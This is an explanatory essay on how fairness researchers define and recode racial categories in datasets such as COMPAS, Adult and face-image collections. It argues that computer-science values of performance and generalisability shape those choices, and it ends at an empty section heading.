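# How computer-science values of performance and generalisability shape racial categories in algorithmic fairness research

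## How fairness research turns race into a variable

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study discrimination by computer systems. They measure whether a system treats social groups differently when it helps to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial, and they design methods to reduce the differences they find. Race is among the groupings they test most often. Before they can test for racial differences, someone has to decide what the racial groups are and who belongs to each. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, observes that researchers give little attention to justifying their categories or to how people end up in them.

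For *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) read 60 papers from the field's leading conference to study how researchers turn race into a variable. They concluded that the categories often reflect US anti-discrimination law, but that the values of academic computer science play an "equally important role" in shaping them. In their account, the pursuit of performance (the accuracy, effectiveness and efficiency of a method) leads researchers to use few racial groups, often only two. The pursuit of generalisability (the capacity of a method to apply beyond the case at hand), they argue, leads researchers to treat race as an abstract placeholder.

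### A field with roots in machine learning

Part of the case rests on the field's origins, since accuracy was one of its concerns from the start. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) grew mainly out of a workshop that Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised in December 2014 at NeurIPS, a prominent conference on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn to predict from examples. In their call for the workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they asked how to achieve high classification accuracy while eliminating discriminatory bias, and which formal fairness properties were meaningful.

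The first full conference met in New York in February 2018, with Barocas as general chair, 17 peer-reviewed papers and an expected audience of over 450. FAccT's press release from that year lists slightly more varied predecessors than Abdu and colleagues do, adding workshops on recommender systems, natural language processing and data transparency to the NeurIPS one. These were also technical gatherings, so the list still supports the view that the conference has its roots in computing. The organisers also wanted lawyers and social scientists to attend, and the two best-paper awards reflect both aims. One went to a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, the other to a case study of a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania. In 2019 the conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists.

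FAccT has since grown a great deal. Its 2026 programme chairs received 985 submissions and accepted 325, of which only 32 focused mainly on system development and deployment. Abdu and colleagues read papers from 2018 to 2020, when the community was small and still forming its habits, and they do not claim that their findings hold beyond that sample.

Much of the field's technical work follows a pattern described in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024). Researchers develop a new fairness method, then benchmark it by running it on existing datasets to support their argument for it. Such an experiment needs data about people, a prediction to make about them, and a numerical measure of how unfair the predictions are.

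### Two measures and a column called A

That number is usually a group fairness measure, which compares a system's decisions or errors between groups. Let A be a column in the data that records each person's group as 0 or 1. Let the decision be 1 when the system gives a person the result under study, such as a loan or a "high risk" label. Demographic parity requires this result to be equally common in both groups. The measure is the difference

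P(decision = 1 | A = 0) − P(decision = 1 | A = 1),

where P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "among people for whom". A difference of zero is parity.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. They proposed equalised odds, which brings in the true outcome Y (whether the borrower in fact repaid, for instance) and compares only people whose outcomes were the same:

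Equalized odds, a fairness criterion, can represent race as a variable, A, that takes the value 0 or 1. It requires that people with the same actual outcome, Y, have the same probability of receiving a positive decision, whichever racial group they are assigned to: P(decision = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(decision = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The equation requires a system to have the same false positive rate across groups (y = 0) and the same true positive rate across groups (y = 1).

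When the decision, the outcome and A each have two values, eight counts are enough to check both measures. The news organisation ProPublica published such counts in 2016 for COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a decision of 1 means a medium or high score. COMPAS gave such a score to 2,174 of 3,696 Black defendants (58.8%) and 854 of 2,454 white defendants (34.8%), a demographic parity difference of 24 percentage points. The scores also fail equalised odds. Among defendants with no new offence on record within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those with a new offence on record, the figures were 72% and 52%.

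Hardt and colleagues explain that deleting the race column does not reliably keep race out of a system's decisions, because other features, taken together, often predict race well enough for the system to reconstruct it. Researchers therefore need the race variable, A, to detect a disparity. The correction that Hardt and colleagues propose also requires A, because it can set a different cut-off score for each group.

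Yet neither formula contains any information about what A is. Hardt and colleagues call their measure "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group. They meant that it doesn't rely on interpreting the other features in the data, but it doesn't rely on interpreting A either. The calculation is the same whether A records race, sex, blood type or the toss of a coin. Hardt and colleagues also allow A to take values "in any space", though they concentrate on the two-valued case because they think it already contains the main difficulties. The field's terms for A are similarly loose. "Protected attribute" comes from law, where it means a characteristic on which discrimination is forbidden, and "sensitive attribute" comes from research on privacy. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) note that in fairness papers such terms mostly refer to whichever variables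 in a dataset the researchers compute their measures for.

The choice of racial categories still changes the measured gaps. ProPublica also published totals for all 7,214 defendants, including those who were neither Black nor white, so anyone can group the same people differently and recompute the gaps. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| How A divides the defendants | Demographic parity difference | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in true positive rates |
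|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white (all others dropped) | 24.0 | 21.4 | 19.7 |
| Black / non-Black | 26.3 | 22.8 | 22.7 |
| Non-white / white | 16.9 | 14.2 | 14.7 |

The scores are the same in every row. The gap narrows in the last row because the non-white group averages Black defendants together with the remaining defendants, whom COMPAS rated as higher risk only 27% of the time, less often than it did white defendants. This regrouping alone reduces the demographic parity difference by nearly a third. Abdu and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, someone could hide discrimination by choosing categories between which a system happens to show parity.

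### Who filled in the race column in COMPAS and Adult

Fairness researchers seldom collect their own data. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed fairness papers published between 2014 and mid-2021 and found that the two most used datasets containing race were Adult (118 papers) and COMPAS (81 papers). The people who recorded race in those datasets therefore determined which racial groups were available for a large share of the field's experiments.

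ProPublica assembled the COMPAS data by obtaining scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the Sheriff's Office of Broward County, Florida, and matching them to court records by name and date of birth. For race, it used the Sheriff's Office's classification, which has the labels black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. Jeff Larson of ProPublica told Hanna, Denton and colleagues, who report this in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), that he did not know how the county had assigned these labels. Police in the United States have no single way of recording race. Some rely on what the person says, some on other state records and some on an officer's observation. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told Hanna and colleagues that a person's race can change between records even within one jurisdiction.

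The Adult dataset has a better-documented history. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted it from the March 1994 round of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households, and donated it to the public UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1996 as a test for machine learning programs. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The repository's *Census Income* page lists five race labels: White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. Fabris and colleagues describe the answers as self-reported. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, interviewers routinely collected the race of household members in person during a household's first month in the survey.

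Adult's race labels come from a federal rule. From 1977, US statistical agencies used four racial categories and recorded Hispanic origin separately, as an ethnicity, according to the Census Bureau's *Results of the 1996 Race and Ethnic Targeted Test*. Adult's race column has those four categories plus Other, and no Hispanic label. Broward County's labels in COMPAS look like the federal ones, but they make Hispanic an alternative to Black and white. A Black woman of Dominican descent could therefore count as Black in Adult and as Hispanic in COMPAS. A researcher who reports that a method narrowed "the Black–white gap" on both datasets has compared groups that the two datasets define differently.

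### Schema, conceptualisation and operationalisation

The two files differ in more than one way, and three terms help separate these differences. A racial schema is the set of categories a study uses, such as Black/white or Broward County's six labels. A conceptualisation is what the study takes race to be, for example a legal class, a social status or a visible trait. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns a conceptualisation into recorded values, such as a question on a form, an officer's glance or a rule for labelling photographs.

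The same person can be classified in three different ways without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a man in Florida has dark skin and Cuban parents. He tells a survey interviewer that his race is Black and reports his Hispanic origin under a separate question. A police officer who arrests him enters "Hispanic" based on his surname and accent. An annotator who has only his photograph places him fifth on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale of skin type from dermatology that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used in 2018 to test face-analysis software.

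Hanna and colleagues classify such records using a scheme from the sociologist Wendy Roth. The man's answer to the interviewer is racial self-classification, the officer's entry is observed race, and the annotator's is phenotype. Roth's scheme also includes reflected race, the race a person believes others see, which none of the three entries records. These dimensions influence one another but do not always match. Health researchers have found people whose self-reported race differs from the race on their medical records or death certificates.

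A study can change its schema and keep its operationalisation, or the reverse. Two studies may both compare Black with white people, yet one may use survey answers and the other an officer's impressions. A third may merge the officer's six labels into two, which changes the schema but still relies on the officer's judgement. The conceptualisation of race can also change within a single paper, as Abdu and colleagues report. A researcher might introduce race as a legally protected class and then run the analysis on skin tone.

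Which record of race a study should use depends on its question. Hanna and colleagues, who object more broadly to treating race as a fixed attribute of individuals, match self-classification to subjects such as population change and rates of disease, and observed race to discrimination and criminal justice. If the worry about COMPAS is that police and courts act on the race they perceive, the officer's entry is probably the better choice, since the survey answer would put the Cuban-American man in a different group from the one the officer perceived. Hanna and colleagues also cite research in which people's racial self-identification shifted with their arrest records, so self-reported race in criminal justice data may partly depend on the same history used to build the risk score.

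## Which racial categories fairness papers use

Fairness researchers rarely explain which racial categories they chose or why, so readers have to infer this from their papers. Abdu and colleagues examined papers from the first three years of FAccT, 2018 to 2020. They searched the proceedings for papers whose abstracts contained a word such as "fair", "bias", "discriminatory" or "parity". They then selected the papers that mentioned race or racism, and removed by hand any that used the words in another sense. Of the 65 that remained, they excluded five extended abstracts, which had too little space to explain a choice of categories, for a final sample of 60.

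Amina Abdu, the first author, did all the coding, which means labelling passages in the papers. For each paper, Abdu noted the racial schema, the treatment of multiracial people and any reason the researchers gave for their categories. Abdu also searched the text line by line for ways of describing race, starting with a list from earlier literature and adding to it, then reread every paper with the full list. Because there was only one coder, nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. This hardly affects the count of papers that compare Black with white people, which anyone can check, but it matters more for deciding whether a passage treats race as social status or minority status.

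### Fourteen schemas in 24 papers

Twenty-four of the 60 papers never set up racial categories. They mention race only as an example or discuss it only as a concept. Of the 36 that do formalise race, 12 leave it abstract, using a mathematical placeholder for a group and letting whoever applies the method decide which group it represents. In most of these papers, the placeholder could equally represent any other social group. The remaining 24 papers name specific groups, and between them they use 14 different schemas.

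| Type of schema | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black / white | 11 |
| White / non-white | 3 |
| Black / non-Black | 2 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The rows add up to more than 24 because some papers use several schemas. The counts still imply that at least 14 of the 24 papers worked with only two racial groups.

The eight papers that went further used nine different schemas, all of which included Black and white. Seven of the schemas had a Hispanic category and five had an Asian one. One paper reported results for seven groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Mixed, White, Other and Unknown), then for five, then for Black and white people alone. Readers cannot tell why the schema changed, or whether "Other" in the five-group version included the Asian and Hispanic people. Four papers used more than one schema, but only one gave a reason, which was to avoid comparisons based on very few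 people.

No paper used the exact schema of the ten-yearly US census. Abdu and colleagues conclude that researchers do not defer to official standards and have a lot of freedom to choose their categories. But an exact match is a strict test. A researcher who compares Black, white, Asian and Hispanic people fails it by treating Hispanic as an alternative to the races, even though all four labels come from federal statistics. The finding is better evidence that researchers rearrange the official categories than that they ignore them.

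### Where multiracial people go

Since 2000 the US census has let people report more than one race. Only 3 of the 24 papers with specific categories disclose how they handled multiracial people. One put them all under a single "mixed" label, one counted them as "other", and one left them out. In the other 21 papers, someone with a Black and a white parent might count as Black, as white, as both or not at all.

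How researchers classify multiracial people can change a fairness result. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 white applicants, 40 of 100 Black applicants, and 16 of 20 applicants who are both Black and white. The demographic parity difference is 20 percentage points if researchers exclude the last group, about 17 if they count its members as both Black and white, and about 13 if they count them only as Black. Abdu and colleagues regard all three options as justifiable, but they worry that publishing norms let researchers choose one without disclosing it. They expect the choice to matter more as the multiracial population grows.

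Fairness papers probably omit multiracial people partly because of the data they use. Neither Adult nor COMPAS has a multiracial label, so whoever recorded race put every multiracial person under another label. Researchers using these datasets can point this out, but they can't tell from the files which people were multiracial.

### What the papers take race to be

Abdu also recorded each paper's conceptualisation of race, meaning how it described the difference between racial groups. Most papers had more than one conceptualisation.

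| What separates the groups | Papers (of 60) | Example of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | 27 | "members of protected classes" |
| Social status | 25 | "historically marginalized groups" |
| Minority status | 17 | "racial and ethnic minorities" |
| Sensitivity | 17 | "sensitive attribute" |
| Social salience | 10 | "socially salient group" |
| A recorded label | 7 | "racial labels" |
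| Observable differences | 6 | "darker-skinned" |
| Personal identity | 4 | "self-reported race/ethnicity" |
| Origin | 2 | "people of African descent" |

Legal protection appears most often, as earlier critics of the field had expected, but in fewer than half of the papers. Social status, which divides people by power, privilege or stigma, is almost as common. The two notions can lead to different comparisons. US law also protects white people from racial discrimination, so researchers cannot tell from legal protection alone which group is likely to be worse off. Minority status depends on a group's relative size, and it suits studies of systems that perform badly for people who are scarce in the training data. But a disadvantaged group can be the majority, as Black South Africans were under apartheid.

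"Sensitive", a term from privacy research, is the vaguest of the common descriptions. Researchers who use it rarely explain what makes race sensitive, and when they do, they tend to use one of the other notions. For instance, in a 2019 comparison of fairness methods, Friedler and colleagues gave their sensitive attribute the value 1 for "the privileged class". Another notion, social salience, concerns whether a group matters in the setting under study. Chouldechova and colleagues applied it in 2018 when they set aside the largest difference in their results, which was between people whose race was "Unknown" and everyone else. They did so because "Unknown" is not a social group.

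Yang and colleagues (2020) changed how they conceptualised race within a single paper. They listed race and colour as separate attributes protected by US anti-discrimination law, but on the next page they used skin colour in place of race because it is easier to see.

Few papers treat race as part of a person's identity. Abdu and colleagues connect this to a general preference at FAccT for fairness and justice over values such as dignity and self-determination.

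### The reasons researchers give

Only 13 of the 60 papers give any reason for their racial schema, including 9 of the 24 with specific categories. Abdu and colleagues sort the reasons into five kinds, and a paper can give several.

The most common reason for choosing particular racial categories, given in five papers, is their relevance to the setting. Borradaile and colleagues (2020), who classified Twitter users by race, called their categories a simplified but reasonable picture of racial divisions in the United States. Another reason, given in four papers, is the available data. Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) treated race and ethnicity as one field because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office stored them that way. Dwork and colleagues (2018) had no information on race or any other sensitive feature, so they used the first column in the file with only two values as a substitute.

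Technical reasons also appear in four papers. Some of the methods that Friedler and colleagues compared accept only two groups, so for those methods they coded the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0. Kearns and colleagues (2019) protected only two attributes, the percentages of white and of Black people in each community, so that checking their results by exhaustive search would be computationally manageable. Borradaile and colleagues merged groups that rarely appeared in their data to make their statistical comparisons more robust.

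Another four papers appeal to earlier research. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) chose the Fitzpatrick scale partly because dermatologists treat it as their gold standard. Two years later, Yang and colleagues justified using skin colour by citing prior work, which Abdu and colleagues identify as Buolamwini and Gebru's paper. Abdu and colleagues see this as an early sign of a choice made for one study becoming a convention. Three papers cite scientific virtues such as reliability or precision. Buolamwini and Gebru considered racial labels unstable and skin type "more visually precise".

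These counts are small, and a few unusually careful papers account for a large share of them. Of the 20 instances across the five kinds of reason, three come from Borradaile and colleagues and three from Buolamwini and Gebru. The stated reasons may therefore differ from those behind the 15 papers that chose specific categories without explaining why. Some of those researchers may have explained their choice in supplementary material, which Abdu did not code.

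### Dropping groups and merging them in COMPAS

The FAccT papers covered many subjects and used many datasets, so some of the variety in their schemas could come from the data. Simson and colleagues removed that source of variation by comparing how different researchers used the same race column. Their corpus was wider than Abdu's, with 142 papers on fair prediction published between 2014 and June 2021 at machine learning conferences as well as fairness venues. Sixty-nine of the papers used COMPAS. Simson and two assistants searched the papers, their supplements and any available code, and could work out how 59 of these had handled the dataset's six race labels.

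One paper kept all six racial labels. Another 38 dropped some of the defendants, and 20 merged some of the labels. In 53 of the 59 papers, only two groups remained. The most common procedure was to keep only the defendants labelled African-American or Caucasian. Only the paper that kept all six labels retained Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. Both groups are so small in the file that separate results for them would be unreliable.

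Dropping and merging racial groups can both produce a race column with only two values, but they affect people outside the two main groups differently. In ProPublica's full file, keeping only Black and white people removes 1,064 defendants, or about 15%, so the experiment provides no evidence about how the system treats them. If the researcher then builds a correction that uses a separate cut-off score for each group, Hispanic defendants have no cut-off.

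Merging groups keeps everyone in the data, so Hispanic defendants do get a cut-off, but it is fitted mainly to other people. In a Black/non-Black split, about 70% of the non-Black group is white. In a white/non-white split, about 78% of the non-white group is Black. The larger population dominates the average in each case, so a system could treat Hispanic defendants much worse than white ones without changing the measured gap much. If a paper drops a group and says so, readers can see that the group is missing, whereas merged results appear to cover everyone.

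The share of papers that ended up with two groups is higher in Simson and colleagues' sample (90%) than among the FAccT papers with specific categories, probably because Simson and colleagues selected prediction experiments, while Abdu's sample also includes audits and other empirical studies. The two samples' findings agree, but they are not fully independent because both samples draw on FAccT papers from 2018 to 2020. The COMPAS count shows that researchers reduced the categories even when the data offered six.

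### When the same label covers different people

Counting schemas can also make the literature look more uniform than it is, because two papers that both compare "Black" with "white" may have sorted people differently. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested this on FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, four photograph datasets that researchers use to study fairness in face analysis. All four sort faces into the same categories: Black, White, (East) Asian and South Asian.

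Khan and Fu could not ask the original annotators how they had chosen their labels, so they trained a classifier on 80% of the faces in each dataset to imitate them. They tested each classifier on the remaining faces from its own dataset and on the faces in the other three. If the datasets drew their racial boundaries in the same places, each classifier should do about equally well on all four.

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on its own dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
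|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Every classifier was less accurate on other datasets than on the one it was trained on. The lowest result was for the classifier trained on BFW, which matched 64% of FairFace's labels, still far above the 25% expected from random guessing among four equal groups. The datasets' definitions of each category therefore agree on typical cases but differ on borderline ones.

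The drop could also have occurred because BFW contains only 800 people, so its classifier may never have seen faces like some of those in FairFace. To test this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Classifiers from the same dataset generally agreed with one another more than the four full classifiers did, despite having far less training data. LAOFIW was the exception. Khan and Fu infer that the datasets follow conflicting rules for assigning race. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because three parts of one dataset share a style of photograph as well as labelling rules, and the shared style could also explain the agreement.

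They then measured how far the four classifiers agreed on each category, using a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was highest for the Black category, at 0.78, followed by Asian at 0.73, South Asian at 0.645 and White at 0.615. In the two datasets with several pictures of each person, the classifiers kept disagreeing about the same people, so the disagreements were not random.

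Khan and Fu think the high agreement on who is Black comes from datasets with a narrow range of Black faces. To check this, they collected photographs of eight ethnic groups and ran all four classifiers on them. Agreement was 0.89 for Gambian faces but 0.58 for Ethiopian faces, 0.94 for Icelandic but 0.49 for Sardinian, and 0.96 for Korean but 0.47 for Filipino. Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the values are rough, but the differences are large. They suggest that the categories work best for people who look the way an annotator expects. A developer who reduces errors for "Black" faces on one of these datasets could therefore find that the improvement is smaller on another.

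Face datasets seldom have documentation detailed enough to resolve such conflicts. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined 92 image databases found through research papers on facial analysis. The databases almost always divided gender into male and female, but had no consistent schema for race. The vast majority gave no source for their categories and did not document how annotators had assigned them, so a fairness researcher would often have had nothing to cite to justify the racial labels.

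### Practice since 2021

There is less evidence on schemas for later years. Simson and colleagues repeated part of their survey on 2023 papers with "fair" in the title from FAccT and ICML, a machine learning conference. Adult was still the most used dataset, with 13 uses. Folktables, a collection released in 2021 as an alternative to Adult, had 10, and COMPAS had 8. Race, sex and gender were still the most common protected attributes. Simson and colleagues did not check how the 2023 papers recoded race, so there is no 2023 figure to compare with the 53 out of 59. Because researchers were still using the same datasets, a sharp change in how they recoded race is less likely, but still possible.

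Newer reviews report more on how often researchers study race than on which groups they compare. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) covers 189 papers on bias in AI from ten years of major conferences. Of these, 57 studied race or ethnicity, often without distinguishing between them, while 151 studied gender. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They identified 254 as focused on race. Three ethics conferences, including FAccT, published 55% of those 254 papers but only 2.5% of all the papers. This method could easily miss a paper that reports racial gaps in its experiments but doesn't mention race in its title or abstract.

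Individual studies of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now often use more than two racial groups, but they still leave out many of the same categories. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) tests models with statistics on Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people, and omits the categories "Multiple Races" and "Other". *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a study of how models represent race internally, limits its clinical analysis to White, Asian and Black patients. The stated reason is that the only suitable dataset had too few people from other groups.

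Two audits of language models as library assistants use a fuller set of racial categories. Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, had six models answer emails from invented library users in six groups: White, Black or African American, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, Hispanic or Latino, and Two or More Races. They then trained classifiers to guess a user's group from the model's reply. If the replies did not differ between groups, the guesses would be right about 16.7% of the time. The only statistically significant result on race was for Meta's Llama 3.1, where the classifier was right 18.6% of the time. Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, ran a similar audit on three freely downloadable models, adding questions typical of public libraries,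 such as how to upload a résumé. They detected no difference by race or ethnicity.

However, the six categories are hard to convey in the emails, because a user's name was the only sign of race. The researchers drew first names without regard to race. They drew surnames from census data and assigned each user a group according to the racial make-up of people with that surname. About 95% of Americans called Wang are Asian, so a user named John Wang would usually count as Asian in the audit, but now and then as White or Black, even though the model receives the same name each time. It is also hard to think of a surname that would indicate to a model that someone belongs to two or more races. The audits therefore had little chance of finding unequal treatment of some of the six groups, even if it existed.

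## What performance and generalisability mean as research values

Abdu and colleagues argue that two values, performance and generalisability, are partly responsible for the field's racial categories. Each value has more than one meaning, and the evidence supports their argument better for some meanings than for others.

### How to find a value in a text

In the philosophy of science, a value is a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope. A disciplinary value is a property that a research field treats as making work good. Well-known scientific values include accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

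Fields rarely publish a list of their values, so researchers infer them from how people recommend their own work. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) counts a sentence as expressing a value if it conveys why something is desirable or undesirable. For example, a claim that a new program outperforms older ones would count as expressing the value of performance.

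*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) labels a sentence with a value even when the sentence reports a shortcoming. For example, it applies the label "generalization" to a sentence in which researchers admit that they studied a model's errors only on its training data. Researchers who mention such a gap evidently think generalization is desirable.

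### Three meanings of generalisability

Performance is the simpler of the two values. *Research Borderlands* (2025), using Jiang and colleagues' definitions, describes it as the success rate of a method or model, often compared with that of rivals and measured by something like accuracy or error rate. Abdu and colleagues define performance more broadly to include efficiency, which usually means using less time, data or computing power. Birhane and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues count efficiency separately, so their performance results are not directly comparable with Abdu's.

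Generalisability is harder to pin down. *Research Borderlands* gives universality, adaptability, robustness, flexibility and extensibility as other names for it. Researchers use the term for at least three different properties:

- **New data:** a model is accurate on cases that were not in its training data.
- **New domains:** people can use one method for different tasks, such as lending and medicine.
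- **Any group:** a formula works for whichever social groups someone enters into it.

Suppose a bank trains a model on 10,000 past loans to predict which borrowers will repay. The model predicts 86% of those loans correctly and 85% of 2,000 loans it was not trained on, so it generalises to new data. It does not generalise to new domains, because it needs credit records and a hospital has none. The learning program that produced the model does generalise to new domains, since the hospital could run it on patient records. But if the program had only 200 patients to learn from, the resulting model might memorise them and fail to generalise to new data, predicting badly for the next 200.

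Demographic parity generalises to any group, since its formula accepts any column of data as the group variable A. The formula makes no predictions, so it has no accuracy to test on new data, but a correction based on it can still fail there. For example, cut-off scores that equalise approval rates for Black and white applicants in one year may leave a gap the next year.

Abdu and colleagues' claim that race becomes a placeholder is mainly about formulas that accept any group, while most of the evidence about values in machine learning concerns new data and new domains.

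### Values in 100 influential papers

The most detailed of this evidence comes from Birhane and colleagues, who studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose highly cited papers because these both reflect and shape a field's values, and conference papers because limited space forces researchers to decide what to emphasise.

The team read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and labelled more than 3,500 sentences. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, then added other values as they found them. In the end they checked each sentence for 75 values and merged some that were close in meaning.

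| Value | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Justice, autonomy or respect for persons | 0% |

The zero is informative because the team looked for ethical values from the start. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no societal need, and 98 mentioned no possible harm. By contrast, 45% of the fairness papers in Abdu's sample express values related to justice.

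Pairs of annotators labelled 40% of the papers to check consistency. They agreed 87% of the time, but a version of Fleiss' kappa, calculated on the values in each paper, was only 0.45, which Birhane and colleagues call moderate. Raw agreement is easily high when most sentences express few of the 75 values, because two annotators who both leave a label blank count as agreeing. The annotators agreed better on which values were most common. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.80. The broad ranking is therefore more reliable than the individual labels, and ordinary disagreement could hardly explain the difference between 96% and zero.

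The 89% for generalisation covers two of the three meanings. Birhane and colleagues merged a general label with one for similar results on training and test data and another for flexibility, such as extending a method to other tasks. None of these labels covers formulas that accept any social group. Researchers used to claiming that a method suits many tasks may well see little reason to tie a fairness measure to one group, but these counts do not measure that.

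Birhane and colleagues also criticise how researchers demonstrate generalisation. A paper typically reports good results on several datasets without justifying the choice of datasets or showing that the results would hold elsewhere. They argue that pursuing generalisation encourages researchers to force different situations into a common format, when some situations may need a different technology or none at all.

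### How an average weights small groups

Another of their criticisms bears more directly on race. The papers consistently measure performance as the share of correct predictions, with every prediction given equal weight. For two groups, this means:

overall accuracy = (group 1's share of the data × accuracy for group 1) + (group 2's share of the data × accuracy for group 2).

Suppose 950 of the 1,000 people in a dataset belong to group 1 and 50 to group 2. A model is right for 90% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, so its overall accuracy is 88%. One engineer raises accuracy for group 1 by 2 percentage points, which adds 1.9 points to the overall score. Another raises accuracy for group 2 by 36 points, to 86%, which adds only 1.8. A ranking by overall accuracy would place the first engineer's model higher.

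Birhane and colleagues conclude that equal weighting is a value judgement, because it can give low priority to people who are rare in the data or in the world. They note that fairness researchers have studied alternatives, but found no discussion of them in the 100 papers. One argument for equal weighting is that it counts each person once. Averaging the accuracies of the two groups instead would count each member of group 2 nineteen times as heavily as a member of group 1. It would also require someone to define the groups, and so to choose a racial schema.

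### Differences between fields of computing

Machine learning is only one part of computer science, and a hundred famous papers may not be typical of it. Jiang and colleagues examined far more text in less depth. They searched 226,600 abstracts for ten values, including performance, efficiency, generalisability, simplicity, openness and a combined category for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. The abstracts were published between 2013 and 2022 at 86 venues in 32 subfields.

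Two of the researchers first labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team used some of these sentences to build a classifier for each value, based on lists of words and phrases, and others to test it. The classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines the share of flagged sentences that express the value with the share of sentences expressing the value that the classifier flags.

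Birhane and colleagues had been much less successful with automatic detection. Most of their simple classifiers scored about 0.5 or less, and they concluded that people still had to read the papers. Their classifiers for performance did better, scoring above 0.75, because researchers express that value in a small and predictable vocabulary. Jiang's counts are therefore probably good enough to compare large fields, but they are of little use for judging any single paper.

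Abstracts in computer architecture and operating systems emphasise efficiency and performance, while those in computer vision emphasise performance, generalisability and novelty. Research on the ethics of computer science, human-computer interaction and computational biology is less likely than traditional computing research to mention simplicity, efficiency or novelty, and more likely to mention openness, which includes reproducibility and collaboration.

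This finding counts partly against Abdu and colleagues' argument. They treat efficiency as part of performance, and if ethics-related computing had simply taken over the values of computer science, it should stress efficiency about as much. But Jiang and colleagues do not list generalisability, or performance in the narrower sense, among the values that these fields stress less. They also found that interdisciplinary fields placed increasing emphasis on performance over the decade. That trend would be expected if computer science were influencing these newer fields, although it covers several fields together and does not isolate fairness research.

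### Universality and contextuality in image datasets

Abdu and colleagues contrast generalisability with contextuality, which means fit to a particular place, history and use. They draw on *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021), which analysed 114 publications about datasets for computer vision, the branch of machine learning that deals with images and video. The sample combined 100 datasets with 13 others that had over 4,000 citations, and covered faces, bodies and objects.

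The team collected dataset creators' statements about what they thought important, grouped them into themes, and noted what the creators left out. They concluded that the creators valued universality at the expense of contextuality. They use "universality" to mean the belief that a large and varied dataset can capture the world in one set of categories. The creators of one face dataset, for instance, called their age estimator "universal owing to the diversity and richness of Internet images".

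The documentation often lacked context. Creators of object datasets rarely discussed where in the world their pictures came from. Of the 100 datasets with images of people, 41 came with information about the people's social or demographic make-up, and the creators did not explain why they had chosen particular identity categories to represent diversity.

Scheuerman and colleagues also found exceptions. One dataset was for recognising live fish in fisheries, and its creators chose and classified images for that purpose. The creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known face dataset, acknowledged that no single distribution of faces is right for every domain.

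The fish dataset also shows that contextuality and generalisability can coexist. A model trained on it could generalise to new pictures of fish with high accuracy but be useless for anything else. Contextuality does conflict with the wish to use one method in every domain or one formula for every group. Applied to race, contextuality would mean choosing categories that matter where people will use a system, so a dataset for Brazil might need different categories from one for the United States.

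The study's weak point is that it draws conclusions from what creators leave out. A creator who does not mention geography may think it unimportant, or may have had no space for it. The team checked samples of each other's coding and discussed the differences, but did not calculate a measure of agreement between coders because they thought the work required too much interpretation.

### How benchmarks help some values to prevail

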